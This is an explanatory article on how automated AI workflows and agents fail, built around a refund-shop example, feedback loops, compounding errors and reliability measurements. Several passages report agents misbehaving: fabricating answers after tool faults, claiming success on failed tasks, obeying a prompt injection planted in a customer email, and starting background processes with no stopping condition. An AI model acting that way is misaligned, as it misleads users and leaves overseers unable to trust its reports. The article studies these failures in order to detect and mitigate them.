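# How AI automation fails in deployment, and how failures are detected and mitigated

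## What an automated AI workflow is, and how it can fail

An automated AI workflow is a sequence of steps in which at least one AI model decides or produces something that later steps act on. Companies use them to answer customers, extract data from documents and write software. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a large body of text and produces its output piece by piece. In a workflow, other software may act on a model's wrong answer before anyone reads it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person believes it.

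### The parts of a workflow

Each run starts with a trigger, such as an incoming email, a time of day or a new row in a database. The run collects input data, which the model processes according to written instructions (the prompt). Tools are other software the model can use, such as a database or a payment service, and a tool call is a request to one of them. Credentials, meaning passwords and access keys, determine which actions and data those calls can reach, and this range is called the credential's permission scope. Memory carries information from one step or run to the next. The output may be a message, a changed record or a payment. Many workflows also have a human checkpoint, where the run waits for a person to approve, correct or reject the model's work.

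Workflows differ most in how the next step is chosen. Anthropic's developer guide, *Building effective agents*, distinguishes systems in which programmers fix the path in code from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. Programmers can put a check between any two steps of a fixed sequence. An agent calls a tool, reads the result and chooses what to do next, repeating this until it finishes or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic uses "workflow" only for the fixed kind, but *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) also applies it to agents, and this wider sense is more useful for discussing failure. Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest design that works, because agents cost more and their errors can compound. Developers also can't test every path an agent might take, because they can't list them all in advance.

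### A refund workflow

An online shop might automate its refunds as follows. A customer's email starts the run. The model identifies the order from the email, and a tool call fetches that order from the shop's database. The model then compares the case with the refund policy in its instructions and decides whether to pay. Refunds above $200 wait for an employee's approval. Another tool call pays the refund, and the model writes the reply. If the workflow is built as a fixed sequence, these steps run in the same order every time. An agent with the same tools might look up two orders, search old correspondence, or pay before checking the date.

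The main ways in which AI workflows fail would look like this in the shop:

- The workflow stores its past decisions as examples for new cases, so one overgenerous refund leads to more of them (a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change its own later inputs).
- The model picks the wrong one of a customer's two orders, and the amount, the payment and the reply all carry the mistake forward (errors that build up over many steps).
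- The shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, nobody updates the instructions, and a workflow that used to be right is now wrong (silent drift).
- A customer who paid half with a gift card fits no branch of the normal path, and the case ends up in a log that nobody opens (an unseen exception).
- The payment key allows transfers to any bank account, although the task only needs refunds to the original card (permissions that are too broad).
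- A customer's email contains a line ordering the model to approve the full amount, and the model obeys it as if the shop had written it (hostile input, here a prompt injection).
- After 150 correct cases in a row, the employee at the checkpoint approves a wrong one without opening the order (human review that misses mistakes).

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers had terms for system failures long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and an error is latent until a message or signal indicates its presence.

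The shop's outdated 30-day rule is a fault. It stays dormant as long as every customer writes within 14 days. When someone writes on day 20, the model marks the order as refundable, and that wrong entry in the workflow's records is an error. The error leads to a failure only if the employee at the checkpoint misses it and the refund goes out.

Separating the terms helps with repair, because one symptom can have several causes. Li and colleagues give the example of a failed tool call. The model may have invented an argument, such as an order number that does not exist. The request may have been valid, but the outside service was down. Or the service may have returned a garbled response that nothing on the agent's side checked. Retrying later makes sense if the service was down, but it won't correct an invented order number.

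Failures also differ in whether anyone finds out about them. A loud failure produces a signal that somebody can act on, such as a crash, an error message or a rejected payment. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of 22 incidents in one continuously running assistant, offers the most practical definition of a silent failure: its error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. A failure can therefore be silent even if it leaves a warning in an unread log or triggers an alert that has lost all mention of its cause. Silent failures in AI workflows usually produce output that looks fine. The term can mislead in older literature, where Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all and call a failure without a warning "unsignaled".

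### Why an AI step can be wrong without an error message

When ordinary software looks up an order that does not exist, it normally returns a "not found" code, and a programmer has already specified what happens next. A language model has no dependable equivalent of that code. It produces text for almost any input, and text based on missing or damaged data can read exactly like text based on good data.

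Part of the explanation lies in how developers train models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare writing a valid statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove a lower bound for a model after its first stage of training:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model produces an erroneous statement, and err_iiv is the error rate when the model's own probabilities are used to sort statements into valid and invalid. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which the paper argues is small at that stage. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, sorting is hard and wrong answers far outnumber right ones, so the lower bound on err is substantial. If a fifth of the birthdays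 in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Later training could in principle teach a model to admit that it does not know. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero, so when developers tune a model to do well on such tests, it learns to guess.

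That argument concerns facts a model should recall from its training, whereas the refund workflow supplies most of its facts during the run. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied this second situation in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, made one chosen tool call go wrong, and compared the final answers with the correct ones over 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of runs ended in a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. When the system denied permission outright, the agents failed honestly in 78.1% of runs and fabricated in 15.3%. When a tool returned part of the data as if it were the whole, they fabricated in 38.3% of runs. In one example, the tool returned half the rows of a table and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

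Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the kind of fault matters more than the model. Their data support that ranking, but both effects are small, with fault type explaining about 6% of the variance in fabrication and the choice of model about 4%. The agents' behavior after a fault is better evidence for their account. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once, so most agents did little to check what they had received. All four models tested were weaker than the one the researchers used to monitor them, and DeepSeek-V4, the best of the four at recovering, still fabricated in 27% of its partial-data runs.

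Checking the format of an answer does not ensure that its contents are correct. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a way to make a model's output follow a schema, a template that sets which fields must appear and what type of value each one holds. At every step, the software blocks text that would break the template. The shop could use this to ensure that every decision contains an order number and a numerical amount. But OpenAI warns that the values may still be wrong. A refund of $480 would fit the template even if the correct amount were $48. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists correctly formatted output that breaks a business rule as a separate source of silent failure.

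The shop also can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims of completion with the actual state of the databases in AppWorld, a set of test tasks in personal apps. Among agents designed to signal explicitly when they are done, the agent claimed success in 75.8% of failures. In the shop, such an agent would tell the customer that the refund is on its way when the payment service has no record of it.

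### Detection, mitigation and the size of a failure

Detection means finding out that an error or failure has occurred. Mitigation means reducing the chance of a failure or the harm it does. Detection achieves little unless it leads to action. In an experiment in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), a consistency check attached a plain warning to suspect tool results, but the agent still reported the suspect figure in 64.4% of runs. With faults in a quarter of cases, 24.6% of answers were wrong without any guard. Letting the harness, the code that carries out the agent's tool calls, decide whether to withhold a bad result reduced this to 3.3%. However, the system then answered only 67% of the tasks, so a workflow built this way needs someone to handle the rest.

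Mitigation can act before, during or after a failure. Prevention stops a failure before it happens. For example, the shop can have ordinary code reject any refund larger than the price of the order, and use a payment key that works only for refunds to the original card. Restricting the key follows the rule of least privilege, which is to give a person or program only the permissions its task needs. Containment limits the damage during a failure. The shop might use a circuit breaker, which automatically stops a process when a measured quantity passes a limit, to halt all payments once the day's refunds exceed $5,000. Recovery after a failure involves reclaiming money, correcting records and returning the system to an earlier working version (a rollback).

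Failures can be compared by how long they went unnoticed, how much damage they did and how much of that damage can be undone. Avižienis and colleagues use similar criteria for severity, including the length of an outage, the extent of data corruption and the ability to recover from it. In AI workflows, the time until someone notices may deserve the most attention. Wu's incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and he estimates that finding a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

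A failure does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose the shop handles 400 requests a day and overpays on 2% of them by $30 each. It loses $240 if someone notices after one day and $14,400 if no one notices for 60 days. Failures also differ in whether they can be undone. The shop may recover an overpayment, but it cannot take back a reply that gave one customer another customer's address.

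### Why there is no overall failure rate

Evidence on these failures comes from mathematical models and simulations, controlled tests, long-term measurements of deployed models, bug reports and incident records, accounts of single cases, staged attacks, studies of human reviewers, and surveys of the people who run the systems. None of it gives a failure rate for AI workflows in general. That would require counts of failures and runs from a representative sample of organisations, and none of this work has such a sample.

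Experiments count both failures and total runs, but the researchers choose the tasks and often the faults. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 traces (about 17%), which are step-by-step records of what agents read, produced and called. The tasks came from two security-focused datasets. Incident records come from real use, but they rarely include the number of successful runs, and they omit failures that nobody has noticed yet. Wu acknowledges this gap in his own collection.

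The mix of failures a study finds can depend heavily on where its records come from. Li and colleagues gathered 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. Failures of outside tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub records but only 2.8% of those from papers. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to which failures are visible in each source, and they do not infer how common such failures are in use. A percentage in this field therefore means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Li and colleagues' 26% is a share of reported failures, while the 26% at the top of Kaynar and colleagues' range is a share of runs that the researchers deliberately tried to make fail.

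## Theory, simulation and recorded cases: feedback loops

A feedback loop can turn a small error into a large one. Whether it does depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a change.

Suppose two online sellers offer the same book. Each day seller A's program sets its price at 0.9 times B's, and B's program then sets its price at 1.2 times A's. A full round multiplies both prices by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. With P₀ as the starting price and g as the gain, the price after n rounds is

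P_n = P₀ · gⁿ

At a gain of 1.08, a $20 book costs $43 after 10 rounds and about $44,000 after 100. If B multiplied by 1.1 instead, the gain would be 0.99 and the price would fall to about $7 after 100 rounds. Prices grow without limit whenever the product of the two multipliers exceeds 1, so a programmer who checked either program alone would find nothing wrong with it.

A feedback loop with a gain below 1 can still multiply errors. If each overgenerous refund that the shop's workflow stores as an example leads to 0.5 more on average, one original mistake becomes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 overgenerous refunds in total. At a gain of 0.9 the total is 10, and at 1 or above it has no limit.

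### The $23.7 million book

In 2011 two Amazon sellers accidentally created a feedback loop in the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Their pricing programs were simple and used no AI. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, tracked the prices after a colleague tried to buy a copy and found two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

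The product of these multipliers is about 1.268, so prices rose by 27% a day and doubled about every three days. The recorded prices are consistent with this rate. The more expensive copy cost about $2.2 million on the day of the discovery, and ten more rounds of increases lead to the peak of $23,698,655.93, which Eisen dates to 18 April.

Both rules made some commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy if someone ordered one. But neither program checked whether its price was plausible. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Four days later the price was back up to $237.19 (Anderson, 2011, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*). Somebody had apparently corrected the price without changing the rules.

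### When a system collects its own evidence

Anyone who opened the Amazon page could see that something was wrong. A feedback loop is harder to spot when a system's decisions determine what data it receives later. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in software that uses crime records to decide where police should patrol.

Their model has one officer, two areas and an urn with a ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains a ball of that color. The model makes the favorable assumption that the officer finds crime in each area at exactly its true rate. The software keeps only the number of crimes, and in the simplest version all records come from patrols.

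If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random, with odds that depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. The system never learns that the areas are alike. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B ends up with all the patrols, with probability 1. The reason lies in the chance that the next new record comes from B:

n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

Here n is the number of balls for an area and λ is its true crime rate. The formula includes n because past records determine where the officer goes. When both areas have the same number of balls, B supplies 52.4% of new records, which is also its fair share of patrols. When B has 60% of the balls, it supplies 62.3% of new records. B's share of new records is always slightly higher than its share of old ones, so its share of the total keeps rising.

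Crime reports from residents don't depend on where officers patrol, so including them weakens the feedback loop, but it doesn't remove it. Ensign and colleagues ran the model with drug crime data from Oakland, California, for the two areas with the most past records. The area with the most records should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the simulation sent it 100% when it used only patrol records. Giving residents' reports equal weight brought the split closer to the correct one, but it still settled on a wrong value.

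Ensign and colleagues correct for the feedback loop by discarding records in proportion to how often the police visit. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time and B 10%, the system drops 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. On average it keeps 0.9 × 0.1 × λ_A records a day from A and 0.1 × 0.9 × λ_B from B, so the records it keeps have the same ratio as the crime rates, λ_A and λ_B. Because the correction only filters the input data, it also works on software whose inner workings are secret. Ensign and colleagues tested it on an implementation of PredPol, a commercial product, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. The forecasts swung wildly from run to run without the correction, and with it they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right ratio.

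The weak point is the assumption that records follow true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, and if they are, the correction might fail. The Oakland crime rates they used were also estimates based on drug use. The simulation therefore shows what the software would do under those conditions, not what any police force did.

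The refund shop would have the same problem if a model chose which refunds to investigate for fraud and then learned only from the fraud its investigations found. Randomly held-out cases are the simplest check. The shop could investigate 2% of refunds chosen at random, whatever the model's score, and estimate fraud rates from only those cases. In the urn model, an officer who picked an area at random each day would learn that two equal areas are equal. This check requires staff to spend time on refunds that look ordinary.

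### When a prediction changes the outcome

In the urn model, patrols change the crime records but not crime itself. Some predictions, however, influence the outcome they predict, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls these performative. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges a high interest rate, which makes it harder for the applicant to repay.

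Their formal account uses θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model. Retraining then follows the rule

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(Z; θ)

where ℓ measures the prediction error. In words, the developers choose the settings with the smallest average error on the data that the current model brought about. A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same settings again, so that further retraining changes nothing.

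Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on a quantity much like loop gain. Let ε be the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit, β a limit on how quickly the slope of the error can change, and γ a measure of how strongly the error curve bends toward a single best answer. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining leaves any two models at most εβ/γ times as far apart as they were. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges on a single stable model. At 0.5, for example, five rounds leave at most about 3% of the original distance.

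At 1 or above, retraining may never settle. A traffic app could behave this way. It predicts a jam on one road, so drivers avoid that road and it is clear. After retraining, the app predicts a clear road, so drivers return and the jam comes back. In Perdomo and colleagues' simplest example, the model's predictions alternate in the same way, between 1 and 0 for ever.

A model can be stable and still lead to bad decisions. The bank's model might be stable because the bank's high interest rates keep causing the defaults the model predicts. Low error after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the bank's decisions are good. The bank would learn more by offering the ordinary rate to a random sample of applicants.

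*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) weakens the conditions needed for stability. It proves that many methods that update a model step by step reach a form of stability no matter how outcomes respond to the model. This stability applies to a random choice among all the versions deployed so far, not to one final model. Getting close to it can require a great many versions, which is a problem for a bank that can't release a new loan model every day. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) addresses this problem.

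### Models that learn from model output

Developers create another loop when they train new language or image models on the output of older ones. The new models can lose quality, a problem called model collapse. It became widely known in 2024, when Shumailov and colleagues reported it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes it as a gradual loss of information about the real data over successive rounds of training.

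The effect is easiest to see with a bell curve fitted to 100 measurements. Each round draws 100 new values from the current curve and fits the next curve to them. Rare values are often missing from a sample, and the next curve then makes them even rarer. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) recounts a proof that the variance, a measure of spread, goes to zero as the rounds continue. If the variance is estimated as the plain average of squared deviations, on average it falls by 1% a round, leaving about 37% after 100 rounds. This estimate is biased slightly downward, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

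In the bell-curve example, new data replace the old data each time. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) instead kept the original data in the training set and added each generation's output to it, and collapse no longer occurred.

Researchers still disagree about how well accumulating data prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a proof that error stays bounded when data accumulate, but the proof covers only linear regression, a simple statistical method. It also cites work in which models collapse even when trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data, and an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* adds that as the synthetic share grows, the final model performs worse than one trained purely on real data.

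Some of this dispute is about what "collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* distinguishes at least four related phenomena, among them error that grows without limit and output that narrows to a few types. Keeping the original data may prevent unlimited error but still leave a model worse than it would have been without synthetic data.

There is a stronger case for continually adding real data than for only keeping the old data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone, and that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. It also cites a proof that training stays stable if the share of real data is high enough. The review applies the same feedback loop to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. If the refund shop fine-tunes its model on past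 decisions, it should keep employees' original decisions and regularly add new ones that employees made without seeing the model's answer.

### Retries and agents that do not stop

A proof shows how a feedback loop must behave under certain assumptions, but finding out how often organisations build such loops requires a count of real systems. There is no good count of loops in daily operations, and most of the recorded costs come from people's own accounts of their bills.

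A retry storm starts when a service slows down and the programs that call it repeat their failed requests. The repeats add to the load, so more requests fail and are retried. When several layers of software retry, the attempts multiply. If an agent, the tool it calls and the code beneath that tool each make up to four attempts, one request can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the service.

A single agent can also run up a bill by repeating a step that cannot succeed. In *The Infinite Loop Problem*, Alex Wu describes an agent at Anythoughts.ai that looked up sales prospects through an outside service. The service refused the agent's requests with an error code meaning "too many requests", but the agent kept sending them. Wu says this cost nearly $400 in one afternoon.

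The broadest evidence on such loops comes from program code. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 public collections of agent code for loops that could repeat costly actions without an effective limit. Their tool raised 74 alarms, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Those projects make up 0.7% of the collections, but the figure can't be applied to workflows in use, because the scan covers only loops visible in the code and the review didn't measure how many loops the tool missed. The 68 cases are also flaws that could cause a runaway, and the code would rarely show whether one ever did.

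One of the flaws is in a project called bisheng, where a loop has no limit on the number of rounds. The program keeps calling the model as long as the model's output includes requests for web searches, so only that output can end the loop. Each round adds text to the conversation, and the program sends the whole conversation back to the model. Popular tools for building agents let developers set a maximum number of rounds, but Hou and colleagues found that developers may leave it out, set it wrongly or attach it to a different part of the program.

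Costs in such a loop rise faster than the number of rounds. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. If each round adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads everything, 10 rounds use 110,000 tokens and 100 rounds use about 10 million.

Agents can also keep each other in conversations that use up resources. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found this in agents with access to email, files and the chat service Discord. In response to harmless requests, the agents also readily started background processes with no stopping condition.

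The most quoted case of this kind is a market-research system that reportedly cost $47,000. In a retelling by PolicyLayer, which sells controls for agents, one agent wrote analyses and another kept asking for more. Weekly spending rose from $127 to $891, then $6,240 and $18,400, before somebody shut the system down after 264 hours. But 264 hours is only 11 days, which doesn't fit four weeks of bills. PolicyLayer also warns that the accounts of the case seem to share one original author. The mechanism is credible, but the $47,000 figure should not count as documented.

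Users' own reports are also hard to verify. *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that the user's spending cap of a few euros did not hold. Fortune (2026) wrote that Amazon reportedly spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving access without usage caps, but nothing in the story suggests that a loop was responsible.

### AI agents on call

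Companies that run online services keep engineers on call to deal with outages. The software entrepreneur Boris Tane has proposed that AI agents respond first and call a person only when they cannot solve the problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, argues that such an agent is a control system because it observes the service, acts to restore it and observes the result. The agent must then assess a situation that includes the effects of its own actions.

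A feedback loop can help or harm. Suppose an agent restarts any server that responds slowly. A restart fixes one slow server, but while it runs, the remaining servers take over the work and become slow enough to be restarted too, which could bring down the whole group.

Hochstein accepts that agents will probably fix many incidents, but he worries about complex ones in which an agent's repair makes matters worse and the agent then tries again. Engineers who join late must then understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done, possibly while it is still acting. Tane's plan avoids this only if the agent recognizes in time that it can't fix the problem. The high rate of false success claims on the AppWorld test tasks is a reason to doubt that it will.

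Hochstein's argument is a prediction, and he cites no outage that happened this way. His main recent example of agents behaving unexpectedly is a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Still, his argument supports two precautions: alerting an engineer after the first failed repair, and giving that engineer a switch that stops the agent.

### Detecting and stopping a loop

Growth rates can expose a loop long before the total looks alarming. An alert for three daily price rises in a row of more than 20% would have caught the Amazon sellers' loop while the book still had an ordinary price. Spending alerts should also track growth, because a high bill alone is weak evidence of a loop. Fortune cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that a task done by an agent can take 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a chatbot exchange.

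Repeated-state checks compare each step with recent ones. If an agent makes the same tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result three times, the harness can stop it. In the forum thread *Antigravity went into a loop and wasted all the tokens I bought*, one user reports that a coding agent answered "Done" over and over until the user pressed stop. A repeated-state check would suit that case, but it would miss two agents that keep rewording the same request. To detect that kind of loop, the harness has to check whether anything outside the conversation has changed, such as the status of an order.

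Limits on steps, time and spending can stop a loop even when nobody understands it. Tunguz, in *What happens when an AI agent gets stuck in an infinite loop*, describes two stuck tasks that a time limit ended after exactly 600 seconds. A limit has to cover the whole loop, including any agents that the first one starts. Code outside the model should enforce the limit and check the budget before each call. A spending cap that relies on hour-old billing data can allow an extra hour of spending.

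The usual remedy for retries is to wait longer before each one. A program that waits 1 second before the first retry and doubles the wait each time takes about 17 minutes to make ten retries, which gives the service time to recover. Adding a small random amount to each wait keeps many programs from retrying at the same moment. A payment request that seems to have failed may have gone through, so each payment should carry a unique reference that lets the payment service reject duplicates.

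A circuit breaker goes further and stops the calls altogether. After, say, five failures in a row, it blocks all requests to the service for a minute, then lets one through as a test and resumes normal traffic only if that request succeeds. A breaker on payments, like the shop's daily refund limit, also needs a person to handle the refunds it blocks, because those customers are still waiting for an answer.

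## Controlled tests of agents: how errors build up over many steps

Every extra step gives a task another chance to go wrong. Suppose each step succeeds with probability a, the steps fail independently, and a single bad step ruins the result. A run of m steps then succeeds with probability

P(success) = a^m

If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, it completes a ten-step task without error in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰). *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a 100-step task succeeds only 36.6% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, and 90.5% of the time when each step is 99.9% reliable.

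Checking each step helps a great deal. Suppose each step is right 95% of the time. If a check catches 80% of the bad steps and every caught step is repaired, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and all ten steps succeed about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If the workflow instead repeats each caught step once, with the same 95% accuracy and no second check, all ten succeed about 89% of the time.

### Recovery and shared causes

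Agents can often repair a bad step. In one test scenario from Roig (2025), *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, an agent has to create two files in a directory that does not exist yet. An agent that overlooks this gets an error message and can then create the directory and try again. Treating the first attempt as a fatal step would overestimate how many runs fail.

Errors can also share a cause. Suppose 5% of the refund shop's emails are so confusing that the agent gets every step wrong, while it gets every step right on the others. Each step then succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole run, however long it is. If the errors were independent, a ten-step run would succeed about 60% of the time.

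An early error can make later ones more likely, as when the agent picks the wrong order and then calculates the wrong amount. In a forecasting case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), later steps produced a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier steps had any substance. If one bad step ruins a run, these later errors don't lower the success rate further, because the run has already failed. But they increase the damage and make the original mistake harder to find.

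Tests on realistic tasks confirm that a task's length alone is a poor predictor of success. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built Thinkingbox, a simulated office with 507 tasks in five fields, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. Retail and insurance tasks are similar in length, averaging 4.4 and 4.7 actions, but 14 models averaged 58.8% success on retail and 33.2% on insurance. The models succeeded on 39.6% of booking tasks, which average 8.8 actions. Under the simple formula, these averages imply a success rate per action of about 89% for retail, 79% for insurance and 90% for booking. Li, Ko and colleagues suggest that models may know standard shopping procedures better. Because the rate varies by type of task, a company using the formula needs to measure it on its own tasks.

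By the same calculation, shortening a workflow from ten steps to five raises the success rate from 60% to 77%. Capping the number of steps can at least limit the cost of a bad run. But shortening a workflow makes it more reliable only if it removes chances to make a mistake. One of Roig's harder scenarios requires an agent to create a tree of directories and files within 20 rounds. The agent can create them one tool call at a time, or write a short program that creates them all in one round. Writing the program leaves fewer decisions to make. By contrast, asking the model to identify the order, apply the policy and set the amount in a single answer would reduce the number of steps but not the number of decisions.

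### Consistency over repeated trials

An average success rate leaves open whether an agent that handled a request today would handle the same one tomorrow. The measure pass^k answers this. It is the probability that k separate trials of a task all succeed, averaged over all tasks:

pass^k = (1/M) · Σ θ_x^k

Here M is the number of tasks and θ_x is the agent's chance of success on task x. Two agents can both succeed in 90% of runs but have very different pass^8 scores. If the first has a 90% chance of success on every task, its pass^8, the chance that all eight trials of a task succeed, is 43% (0.9⁸). If the second always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is much easier to use, provided the shop can find out which requests it fails on and send those to an employee.

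The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. It suits work where someone can pick out the good attempt, such as coding with reliable tests. It is a poor measure for customer service, where a wrong refund affects the customer even if another attempt would have been right.

Li, Ko and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every Thinkingbox task. Each run started with a fresh copy of the databases. Ordinary code then compared the final records with the required ones, and any missing or extra change counted as a failure. The comparison below covers five of the 18 models: Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and four commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

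| Model | Success in one run | pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |

For most models, pass^20 is somewhat higher than the share of tasks passed in every run, because the estimate gives partial credit for tasks passed in, say, 19 runs.

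GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 perform almost equally on a single run but very differently over 20. Kimi-K3 passed 94% of the tasks at least once, but only 13% every time. Astra got the same result in all 20 runs on 75% of the tasks. Independent errors spread evenly over all tasks would produce very different results. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of passing every task, its pass^20 would be about 0.03%.

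In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. All the models had low consistency, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over the two years.

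The newest models in that study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the Thinkingbox results suggest some progress since. GPT-5.4 had the same outcome in all 20 runs on 34% of tasks, while Astra did so on 75%. However, much of Astra's consistency comes from failing the same tasks every time, and a task that fails in every run also scores 1 on the Princeton measure.

Repeating identical requests in a test can also make an agent look better than it is. Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions without changing their meaning, as when one customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan", and many models did worse. The shop's customers won't all use the same words, so its own trials should include several phrasings of each request.

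An agent's stated confidence would help the shop decide which cases to hand over. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. Average confidence was closer to the actual success rate in recent models than in older ones. Recent models' confidence also distinguished successes from failures better in simulated customer service, but showed no clear improvement on GAIA, a set of research tasks that require web browsing and file handling.

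### What goes wrong in failed runs

To repair an agent, developers need to know how it fails as well as how often. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven software frameworks in which several agents work together. From a collection of more than 1,600 traces they developed MAST, a list of 14 failure modes in three categories:

- System design, such as an agent that repeats steps, loses the earlier conversation or doesn't recognize when to stop.
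- Misalignment between agents, such as an agent that guesses when it should ask for clarification, drifts away from the task or takes an action that doesn't match its own reasoning.
- Task verification, such as an agent that stops too early or checks its result badly and declares success.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, February 2026) used the list to label 310 traces from three models on IT operations tasks, where agents have to find the cause of a computer outage. Average recall (the share of correct answers that the agent found) was 75.5% for Gemini-3-Flash, 28.6% for Kimi-K2 and 12.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. Failed runs contained an average of 2.6 different failure modes for Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 for Kimi-K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B.

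Sebin and colleagues describe the GPT-OSS-120B runs as cascades in which a small early mistake sets off the rest. The averages are consistent with that, but also with a weaker model making more unrelated mistakes. Better evidence of cascades is that GPT-OSS-120B lost track of earlier conversation in 24% of its traces, compared with 7% for Kimi-K2 and none for Gemini-3-Flash. An agent that has forgotten which alert it was investigating will probably get later steps wrong too.

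Comparing failed runs with successful ones helps to separate serious faults from harmless ones. More than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, so a rule that stopped every agent at its first repeated step would end many good runs. Repetition can be reasonable, as when an engineer checks a server several times to see whether it has recovered. Bad verification was 52% more common in Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues call bad verification fatal in one passage and recoverable in another, but the data show only that it is strongly associated with failure.

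MAST also has a limited range. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers agents that share a process and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep their information private, and finds that three MAST modes, including step repetition, do not arise in that setting. It also adds new modes that occur only when agents have separate owners or private information.

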